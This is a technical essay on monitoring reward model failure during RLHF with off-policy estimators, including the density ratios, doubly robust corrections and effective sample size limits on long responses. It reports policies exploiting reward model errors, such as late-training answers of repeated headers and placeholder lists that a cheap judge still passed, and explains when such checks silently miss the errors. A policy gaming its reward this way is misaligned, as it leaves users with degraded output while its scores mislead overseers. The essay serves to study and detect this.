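# Detecting reward model failure during policy training with off-policy evaluation

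## Why does a reward model become unreliable as the policy it trains changes?

A reward model is a learned function that scores responses to prompts as a substitute for human judgement. Developers use one to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarizing an article or giving medical advice. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. But the responses people compared came from the language model before this training. As its responses change, the scores can stop matching what people would have said about them. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that estimate how one decision rule would perform using data produced by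 another. It might detect this mismatch without new human labels.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In this setting, a policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a given prompt. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the policy.

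To collect feedback, the developer samples two responses to the same prompt from the *labelling policy*, written μ, and an annotator picks the better one. The labelling policy is usually a model already trained to imitate example answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%, so the labels are noisy from the start.

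The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still describes reward models of this type as the default. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Two responses with equal scores are each predicted to have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model r̂ to minimize the average of −log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)). The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the winner scores 2 higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

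Reinforcement learning then changes the *current policy*, written π, which normally starts as a copy of μ. The quantity it maximizes is the average of

r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))

over the current policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for making a response much likelier than it used to be, and β sets how strongly. Its purpose, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put it, is to keep the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model learned, where its errors are hopefully small.

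To illustrate the remaining quantities, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one short, one medium and one long. The medium one is good (true reward 1) and the others are useless (true reward 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, annotators give these scores directly instead of comparing pairs.

| Response | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Density ratio w | True reward | Predicted reward | Residual |
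|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.58 | +0.42 |
| Long | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The *density ratio*, or importance weight, w, is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the labelling policy. For the long response, w is 4.5. The *KL divergence* is the average of log w over the current policy's responses, here 0.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The *residual* is the true label minus the reward model's prediction for the same response.

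### Over-optimization

In the toy case, the average predicted reward rises from 0.45 under the labelling policy to 0.71 under the current one, while the average true reward stays at 0.45. If training continues until the policy always gives the long answer, the predicted reward reaches 0.95 and the true reward falls to zero. This rise in the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls is called over-optimization.

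Measuring the true reward during training with human annotators takes many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of the annotators. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy. Because the gold model can score any response without human labels, they could track a stand-in for the true reward throughout optimization.

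They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula, fitted on n up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both helped. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues later reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, including when they deliberately flipped a quarter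 of the labels.

The experiments use a gold reward model in place of human annotators, so they leave out any gap between what annotators mark as better and what they want. Gao and colleagues also concede that reward models may share errors with one another that they do not share with people.

The same pattern appears in a current method that uses a different kind of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The reward came from a cheap language model that checked each answer against a list of written criteria, not from a Bradley–Terry model. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to a separate set of medical prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer. Both scores rose at first. Near step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's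 score on the same held-out prompts kept rising to 72%. The reward on the training prompts reached around 98% by the end. In a companion run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell further, by about 22 points from its peak.

If the stronger judge were harsh by a fixed amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the training judge's curve rises. A bias that changes along with the policy could produce that pattern, and Yang and colleagues admit the curves alone can't rule it out. Their breakdown by criterion makes it less likely. Almost all of the training judge's mistakes were passing criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

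### Misspecification, extrapolation and selection

The reward model in the table fails because it is linear in response length, while the true reward rises and then falls with length. A least-squares fit to the responses of the labelling policy, μ, slopes upward because long responses are rare there, and a line that fits them poorly can fit the others better. A fit to the responses of the current policy, π, slopes downward by the same amount. Even unlimited labels on μ's responses would give the same upward line. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the general argument. If no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, the best setting for μ's responses is generally not the best for π's, and the reward model stays wrong for π however many labels on μ's responses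 are added. The assumption seems reasonable for human preferences. This failure is hard to notice because the average residual in the table is exactly zero under μ, even though it is −0.26 under π.

The mismatch can also exist before the first update. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark study of reward models, found that training results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used to train the policy, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

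A more flexible reward model can avoid the straight-line problem and still fail when it extrapolates. Many functions fit the same comparisons but disagree about responses unlike any in the data, and the labels don't determine which function is right. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had come to overrate responses containing apologies. This error presumably does little harm on ordinary responses, where apologies are occasional, but the annotators never had to judge a policy that apologizes in every answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that such failures are harder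 to anticipate than ordinary noise, because behaviour changes sharply once optimization leaves the familiar range.

Any reward model overrates some responses similar to its training data and underrates others, and optimization favours the overrated ones. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the variances differ, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). This selection effect shrinks the gain but does not reverse it, which is why Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in their curves mainly to extrapolation.

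The conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not especially rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero and no real improvement, by occasionally producing a hugely overrated response. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so for now this failure is more a possibility than a demonstrated problem.

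Statisticians call the effect of selection the winner's curse, and it can be hard to detect even outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with the simulation built so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. The standard method, which scores a new policy by the outcomes a fitted model predicts, still reported employment gains of about 60%. Neither accurate predictions on held-out data nor separate samples for choosing and evaluating the policy prevented this. The model's errors were small on the historical data but large on the cases the new policy favoured. Misspecification and selection combined to produce the false gains, and I'd expect the same in RLHF, where nothing separates the two causes.

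Some reward model errors are harmless. If the reward model overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours. A changing policy also doesn't always expose errors. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy in 100 steps of training.

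### Formal and effective support

The old data contain more evidence of some of these causes than of others. In the toy case, one labelled response in ten is long, so the old data already contain the residual of −0.95 that reveals the problem. Pure extrapolation leaves no such evidence, because nobody labelled similar responses.

On paper this second situation never arises. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, a function whose outputs are always above zero, so every string has some probability under the labelling policy. Ackermann and colleagues rely on this when they reweight old data: the density ratio is finite for any response the current policy might give. Call this formal support. (It holds only if the developer samples from the full distribution. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens breaks it.)

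Effective support is much smaller, covering only the responses that the labelling policy produces often enough to appear in a dataset of realistic size. If μ produces a certain style of answer once in a million responses, a dataset of 100,000 responses will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. If the current policy answers in that style half the time, the density ratio for the style is 500,000, but there is most likely no labelled response to apply it to. The formula is still valid, but without an example, the data contain no information about the quality of that style.

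How far can a policy move before it runs out of labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward is at most

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

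where q is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data carry no information about any other, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those. The best of N normal draws lies only about s√(2 log N) above the mean.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(qM), where M is the number of comparisons and q is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. For 300,000 comparisons, that is about 12.6 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 8 nats if one in a hundred is. A hundred times more data adds only 4.6 nats. The constants are loose, so these figures are not safety limits. The independence assumption is also strong, since a real reward model learns something about responses it has not seen.

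The experiments nonetheless fit the predicted shape. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish very quickly.

### The price of knowing

Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs would show directly whether the reward model is still reliable there. Casper and colleagues observe that without labels in the region the policy is exploring, over-optimization is difficult to detect during training. The usual remedy is to collect new preferences at intervals. Collecting too often wastes labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

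Those labels are slow and expensive to collect from people, and automated substitutes also cost money. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues ran it only at periodic checkpoints. Small declines are also hard to detect. The medical score fell from its peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. If each response either passed or failed, a three-point difference would be two standard errors from zero only with roughly 1,900 independent labels at each of two checkpoints.

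The old labels, by contrast, are already available. Anyone with access to both the old and current policies can compute the density ratio of every labelled response, and can compute the residuals by comparing the labels with the reward model's predictions. An off-policy estimator that combined these ratios and residuals into a usable warning would need no new labels.

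## How could off-policy evaluation reveal the reward model's errors?

The estimators come from problems simpler than writing text. For example, a website shows each visitor one advertisement and learns only whether the visitor clicked on it. Its owner wants to know how a different rule for choosing advertisements would perform, using only the old records. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) studies this kind of problem, where the data contain rewards for the choices the old policy made but not for the alternatives. RLHF has the same structure, with the prompt in place of the visitor, the response in place of the advertisement, and the annotator's label in place of the click.

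### Four estimators

The goal is to estimate the current policy's value, V(π), which is the average true reward of its responses. Suppose the developer has n labelled responses from μ, where response yᵢ to prompt xᵢ has label rᵢ and density ratio wᵢ. The developer can also sample N new, unlabelled responses from π.

The direct method averages the reward model's predictions on the new responses:

V_DM = (1/N) Σ r̂(xⱼ, yⱼ), with each yⱼ sampled from π.

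This is the average reward that an RLHF run already reports at each step, so anyone who judges a run by that average is using the direct method. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, call the same calculation "Direct" when it uses a language model judge's scores, which they first calibrate against a small set of better labels. Dudík and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained without regard to which policy it will evaluate, so it may be accurate mainly on responses that π rarely gives.

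Inverse propensity weighting uses the old labels and no reward model:

V_IPW = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ.

A response that π gives eight times as often as μ gets a weight of eight. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace this weighting to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling. Dudík and colleagues define the weights for policies that always make the same choice in the same situation. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, divide π's probability of a response by μ's, which also covers policies that choose at random, as language models do.

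The weights average to 1 over all the responses μ could give, but they rarely do so in one dataset. The self-normalized form divides by their actual sum:

V_SN = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Jiang and Li call the self-normalized estimate weighted importance sampling. They note that it is slightly biased in small samples but converges to the right answer as data accumulate, and that it has lower variance than the plain estimate. It also suits rewards whose zero point is arbitrary. If the developer adds 10 to every label, V(π) rises by 10, and so does the self-normalized estimate. The plain estimate rises by 10 times the average weight, which is 7 if the average weight is 0.7 and 15 if it is 1.5.

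The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds a reweighted average of residuals:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

Dudík and colleagues credit this formula to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it in 1976. If the reward model predicts zero for everything, the formula reduces to inverse propensity weighting. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to ranked lists and describes the second term as a correction of the reward model's error.

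Dudík and colleagues tested three of these estimators on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen class per example. The direct method was clearly biased because its linear reward model fitted poorly. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator was more precise. But the conditions were easy because the data-collection policy chose uniformly among at most 26 classes, so every probability was known exactly and no weight could exceed 26.

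Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences of decisions. Their version works backwards from the last step, and for a reward without discounting it is

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t(r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where ρ_t is the density ratio for step t alone, Q̂ predicts the reward still to come after action a_t in state s_t, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. For a language model, each token would be an action. This version needs a prediction of the final reward from every partial response, and an ordinary reward model scores only complete ones. The simpler formula treats the whole response as one action and needs nothing beyond the reward model.

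### The weighted residual

The correction term is the part that could serve as a warning. Write e(y) for the residual of response y to a given prompt. The reward model's mean error on the current policy's responses is

Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · e(y) = Σ μ(y)w(y)e(y).

The middle step only multiplies and divides by μ(y). It rewrites the left side, an average over responses that nobody has labelled, as an average over the labelling policy's responses, which have labels. We can therefore estimate the reward model's mean error on new outputs by averaging w times the residual over the old labelled responses.

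Landesberg and Narayan note that the true value minus the model's value is, by definition, the mean residual under the new policy. They measure that residual with a few fresh labels. Reweighting would use old labels instead.

In the following example, the labelling policy gives two types of response, and the reward model scores type A correctly but overrates type B.

| Response type | Probability under μ | Probability under π | w | True reward | Predicted reward | Residual |
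|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The mean error is 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 under μ and 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 under π. Reweighting the old responses gives 0.9 × 0.22 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 × (−0.2) = −0.16, which is the error under π. The direct method puts the current policy's value at 0.52, and adding the correction gives the true value, 0.36. (Training on these scores alone would not move the policy towards B, since A scores higher. The example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a case of over-optimization.)

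A real dataset is a sample, so its proportions vary. A set of 100 labelled responses will contain 10 of type B on average, but about 12% of such sets will contain 6 or fewer.

| Estimator | With 10 of type B | With 6 of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Self-normalized | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Doubly robust | 0.36 | 0.42 |

With 6 responses of type B, the correction is −0.10 instead of −0.16, so it still has the right sign but understates the error. Kang and Schafer describe a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which gives a correction of −0.14.

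Averaging the residuals without weights, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, works when the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same policy. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *OTROPE* that when the policy changes, the bias of this method equals the difference between the mean residuals under the two policies. In the example the difference is 0.14, so the unweighted average corrects only 0.02 of an error of 0.16.

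That difference is also more useful for a warning, because overrating every response by the same amount does no harm. The weights average to 1 under μ, so the change in mean error from μ to π equals the covariance between the weights and the residuals under μ. If the responses that π makes more likely are overrated by the same amount as the rest, the covariance is zero, and the policy can drift a long way without changing the mean error.

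Xiang and colleagues tested the estimators on real text from RewardBench 2, using labelled responses from one pool of models to estimate how often another pool's responses would win a comparison. A group of small language models supplied the predictions. With 1,600 labels, and with responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans as the target, the average error was 0.256 for the direct method, 0.129 for the doubly robust estimator, and 0.105 for the same correction without weights. Across two benchmarks, with two targets each and two ways of combining the small models, the weighted correction beat the unweighted one in three of eight comparisons. Most of the improvement over the direct method therefore came from having human labels rather than from weighting them.

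This is discouraging but not decisive, because Xiang and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and so trained a classifier to approximate the density ratios. A developer monitoring its own training run could compute the ratios from the two models.

### What the calculation assumes

The identity requires overlap, meaning that μ must assign nonzero probability to every response that π might produce. If the developer's sampler discarded unlikely tokens, the weighted residual omits the reward model's errors on any response the sampler ruled out, however many labels there are.

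When overlap holds only formally, the estimate tends to miss the reward model's errors with no sign that anything is wrong. If the example had 20 labelled responses instead of 100, about 12% of such datasets would contain no response of type B. Every residual would then be zero, so the correction would be zero and the reward model would look perfect. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that if the average weight in the dataset is close to zero, the correction is also close to zero, and the doubly robust estimate keeps nearly all of the direct method's error. The average weight provides a partial check because it should be near 1, and in a dataset with no type B responses it is 0.22.

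The log-probabilities must also be accurate. The developer computes each weight as exp(log π(y|x) − log μ(y|x)), where μ must be the distribution that actually produced the responses, including the sampling temperature. Landesberg and Narayan checked their log-probabilities using a clone of the policy that had produced their data. Every weight should have been 1, for an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision) of 100%. They got 26%, so the probabilities were unreliable even without policy drift. They obtained the probabilities through a commercial interface, and a developer with direct access to both models may do better.

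Labels must mean the same thing whichever policy wrote the response. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) explains how usage logs break this condition. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly. The ratings then reflect who chose the model as well as what it wrote, and reweighting the responses cannot separate the two. The paper's solution is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The problem is less serious for standard RLHF data, where annotators judge whatever responses they receive. It matters more if the labels are ratings from a deployed product, or if the annotation guidelines have changed since the developer collected the labels.

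The weights above correct for a change in the responses to a given prompt, but not for a change in the mix of prompts, which also has to be accounted for. If the policy trains on different prompts from those in the labelled data, the corrected estimate still measures the reward model's error on the labelled data's mix of prompts.

Jiang and Li also require that neither the predicted rewards nor the new policy depend on the labels used in the correction, a condition that is easy to violate in RLHF. If a reward model has memorized its training labels, its residuals on them are near zero, and so is the correction after reweighting. The developer therefore has to set aside some labels before training the reward model. Jiang and Li allow the same data to shape both the reward model and the policy, so one held-out set is enough. But that set stops being independent if the developer repeatedly evaluates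 checkpoints on it and keeps the one that looks best.

The formulas assume a numerical label for each response, but RLHF data usually consist of comparisons. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) gives a version for pairs. The residual becomes the annotator's choice (1 if they preferred the first response, 0 if they preferred the second) minus the predicted probability that they would prefer the first. The method then estimates how often π's responses would be preferred to μ's, so the labels and the reward model don't need to have the same zero point.

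### What double robustness promises

The doubly robust estimator converges to the true value if either the reward model or the weights are correct. If the reward model is correct, the residuals average to zero for every response, so they still average to zero when multiplied by the wrong weights. If the weights are correct, the correction removes the reward model's error, however large.

Double robustness gives some protection against false alarms, because bad weights will not make a correct reward model look systematically wrong. Random false alarms remain possible, since a large weight also multiplies the noise in a label. But a warning has to work when the reward model is wrong, and its accuracy then depends entirely on the weights.

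Dudík and colleagues derive what happens when both are wrong. Adapted to a policy that chooses at random, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average over π's responses of

(r̂ − r) × (1 − ŵ/w),

where ŵ is the weight actually used and w is the correct one. The direct method's bias is the average of r̂ − r alone. Multiplying two small errors gives a much smaller one, which is why the estimator often does well when both parts are roughly right. Suppose the weight for type B comes out as 6 instead of 8. The correction is then −0.12 and the remaining error is 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the direct method.

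If the estimated weight is 20, the correction is −0.40 and the estimate is 0.12, which is further from the true value of 0.36 than the direct method's 0.52. In general, correcting a response's predicted reward makes it less accurate once the weight exceeds twice its correct value. Doubling the weight takes an error of 0.69 nats in the log weight, or a consistent error of 0.0014 nats per token over a 500-token response.

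A warning can still be useful when the weights are somewhat inaccurate. A weight that is too large exaggerates a real error, so the alarm is still justified, but one that is too small shrinks the correction towards zero and can hide the failure.

Kang and Schafer ran the best-known test of what happens when both models are slightly wrong. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210 and hid about half of the outcomes in each sample, with a probability related to the outcome. One model predicted the missing outcomes, and the other estimated the probability that an outcome was observed. Both models used distorted versions of the right variables, yet their fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and the usual diagnostic checks showed little sign of a problem.

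Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 units each, averaging the outcome model's predictions gave a root-mean-square error of 1.7, while the doubly robust estimator gave 157. A few very large weights caused much of the doubly robust estimator's error, but its median error was also higher, at 5.3 compared with 1.15 for the outcome model. With correct weights and the same wrong outcome model, the doubly robust estimator had a root-mean-square error of 1.75 and almost no bias.

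In their *Rejoinder* (2008), Kang and Schafer discuss the criticism that the wrong outcome model in this simulation was so nearly right that it was almost certain to perform best. The criticism matters here because a reward model that has failed on the current policy's outputs is not nearly right, so the direct method would perform much worse. But the weights would still be a problem, because they caused the extreme errors in the simulation and would be just as extreme alongside a worse outcome model.

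### The gap between estimates as a check

The correction is the doubly robust estimate minus the direct one, so a developer could watch for a large gap between the two. Rhee (2026) used a check of this kind in medicine in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. Rhee trained treatment policies on the records of 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry and asked whether they would do better than the physicians. Each record had two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six possible treatments.

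The main estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation, the direct method for a sequence of decisions. It trains a model to predict the reward that follows each decision under the new policy, then averages the predictions. Rhee compared its estimate with a doubly robust one and counted the two as agreeing if they differed by at most 0.02.

The study used several rewards. The standard one depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months. Rhee suspected that this reward measured how ill patients were on arrival as much as how well treatment worked. The residualized reward subtracted the disability that a separate model predicted using the patient's condition at admission.

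| Reward | Estimated improvement over physicians | Gap between the two estimates | Within 0.02? | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.055 | No | 0.21% |
| Residualized | +0.0033 | 0.007 | Yes | 2.5% |

The standard reward produced a barely significant improvement (p = 0.048). This result failed the check, and Rhee had other reasons to distrust it. With the residualized reward, the estimates agreed and the improvement was no longer significant (p = 0.132).

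The gap of 0.055 could reflect a fault in the fitted model, the capping of the weights, or chance, so it does not show which estimate was wrong. Under the standard reward, the effective sample size was about 94 patients out of 44,894, and the largest weight was close to 10¹⁵. Rhee capped the weights at 10 for the doubly robust estimate, which reduces the noise but means the correction no longer estimates the true error.

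Other differences also confound the comparison between rewards. Each reward produced its own policy, and the policy trained on the residualized reward had about twelve times the effective sample size. The rewards differ in scale too. The admission model explained 70% of the variance in disability, so subtracting its predictions reduces the standard deviation to about 55% of its original size. If the gap shrank in proportion, it would fall from 0.055 to 0.030 even if the estimates were no more accurate.

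Both estimates also used the same reward, so their agreement doesn't show whether that reward measures the benefit of treatment. Rhee investigated that question by changing the reward. RLHF has an equivalent limit because the weighted residual compares the reward model with the labels. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model that reproduces their preference will have small residuals and pass the check.

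The tolerance of 0.02 was too large for the effects in the study. It is about three times the larger improvement in the table and six times the smaller one. Even the gap that passed, 0.007, is twice the improvement estimated under the same reward. Two estimates could fall within the tolerance even if one showed the new policy doing better than the physicians and the other showed it doing worse. A monitor for reward models would need a tolerance smaller than the errors it must detect, and weights stable enough to measure a gap that small.

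## How quickly does reweighting become unusable on long text?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its density ratio is also a product:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T,

where T is the number of tokens and ρ_t is the current policy's probability for token t, given the text before it, divided by the labelling policy's. If every ratio is 1.05, w is 1.6 after 10 tokens and 17,000 after 200. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, a method for training on responses from an older version of the policy, note that the variance of w grows exponentially with length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) gives the same reason for avoiding whole-response weights in training.

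An example in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) can be read as a toy language with two tokens, A and B. The labelling policy picks A half the time and the current policy picks it 70% of the time, so each A multiplies the weight by 1.4 and each B multiplies it by 0.6. A typical 100-token response from the labelling policy has 50 A's and a weight of 0.00016. A typical response from the current policy has 70 A's and a weight of about 3,700, but the labelling policy writes a response with at least 70 A's only about once in 25,000 attempts. Almost every response from the labelling policy therefore adds very little to the reweighted estimate, and most datasets contain few or none of the responses with large weights.

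Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each token adds the same amount to the KL divergence, the total grows in proportion to length. In the toy language each token adds 0.082 nats, so 100 tokens add 8.2 nats. The spread of log w grows more slowly, roughly with √T if the tokens' contributions are close to independent.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much data survives reweighting is

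ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals n when all n weights are the same and 1 when a single response has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, relate it to the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the variance of w under the labelling policy:

ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² is the average of w² under μ.

In the earlier example with response types A and B, whose weights were 0.22 and 8, the average of w² is 6.4, so 100 labels have an effective sample size of about 16. In the toy language, the average of ρ² for one token is 1.16. For a whole response of T tokens, the average squared weight is 1.16^T, which is 4.4 at 10 tokens and 2.8 million at 100.

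Real text has no such exact formula, but log w is a sum of many small terms, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. Suppose log w has variance s² under μ. Because the weights average 1, the mean of log w must be −s²/2. Under π the variance is the same and the mean is +s²/2, which is the KL divergence. The average of w² under μ is exp(s²), and therefore

ESS/n ≈ exp(−2 KL).

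The formula gives 13.5% at 1 nat and about 1 in 22,000 at 5 nats. For the toy language at 100 tokens, it gives 1 in 14 million, while the exact value is 1 in 2.8 million. The formula is best used for order-of-magnitude estimates because the average of w² depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least accurate.

### How many labels are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a result that uses the KL divergence instead of the variance. Write L for the KL divergence and f for the quantity being averaged, which here is the residual. With n = exp(L + t) labels, the expected absolute error of the plain weighted average is at most

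‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f under π, and P is a probability over π's responses. With only exp(L − t) labels, the average weight is likely to fall well short of 1, its true value. Both halves of the theorem are informative only if log w stays close to its mean under π. When it does, about exp(KL) labels are both necessary and sufficient.

The table applies both formulas to a policy that has drifted by 0.05 nats per token.

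| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) | ESS as a fraction of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 | 13.5% |
| 40 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 5 | 148 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |

The figure of 22,000 labels for a 200-token response is a rough estimate, because the theorem fixes the exponent only to within the typical spread of log w, which is about 4.5 at 10 nats. Moving the exponent by that much in either direction gives a range of 250 to 1.9 million labels. Under the normal approximation, the largest weight in a dataset of 22,000 labels is typically around 1,800, and responses with larger weights make up about 70% of the current policy's output. With 2 million labels, responses with weights above the dataset's largest still make up about a third of the output.

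The theorem's lower bound concerns the hardest quantity to estimate, and some residuals are much easier. If the reward model overrates every response by the same amount, the self-normalized estimate recovers that amount from a single label. But Chatterjee and Diaconis also construct a hard case for self-normalized weights. If the reward model is accurate except on responses whose log weight exceeds L − t/2, a dataset of exp(L − t) labels has at least a 1 − e^(−t/2) chance of containing none of these responses. When it contains none, the estimated error is zero, even though these responses may be most of what the current policy writes. This case resembles over-optimization, where the worst errors are likely to have large weights because optimization favours overrated responses.

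The KL budget of Aouad and colleagues has the same form, at most about log M nats for M comparisons. A policy therefore exhausts the information in its labels at roughly the same drift at which those labels become too few for reweighting.

### Why the two rules differ

At 10 nats, the KL rule gives a requirement of 22,000 labels, while the variance rule gives hundreds of millions. Under the normal approximation, a typical response from π has a log weight near KL, while the responses that contribute most to the average of w² have log weights near 3 KL. At 10 nats, even the current policy produces a log weight above 30 in only about one of every 260,000 responses. Most datasets can therefore give a tolerable estimate even though the variance, which averages over all possible datasets, is enormous.

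*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the fact that the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, very large ones. In an example adapted from the paper, the samples come from a normal distribution with variance 1/2 and the target has variance 1. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the variance of the weights is infinite.

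The variance is also hard to measure. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, compared the KL and chi-squared rules for a normal distribution shifted by 3.5 standard deviations, a KL divergence of 6.1 nats. The KL rule gave a necessary sample size of 217, and the chi-squared rule gave about 10,000. The second figure was estimated from 100 million simulated draws, but the exact formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives about 170,000. The simulation presumably underestimated it because the weights that contribute most to the variance were too rare to appear.

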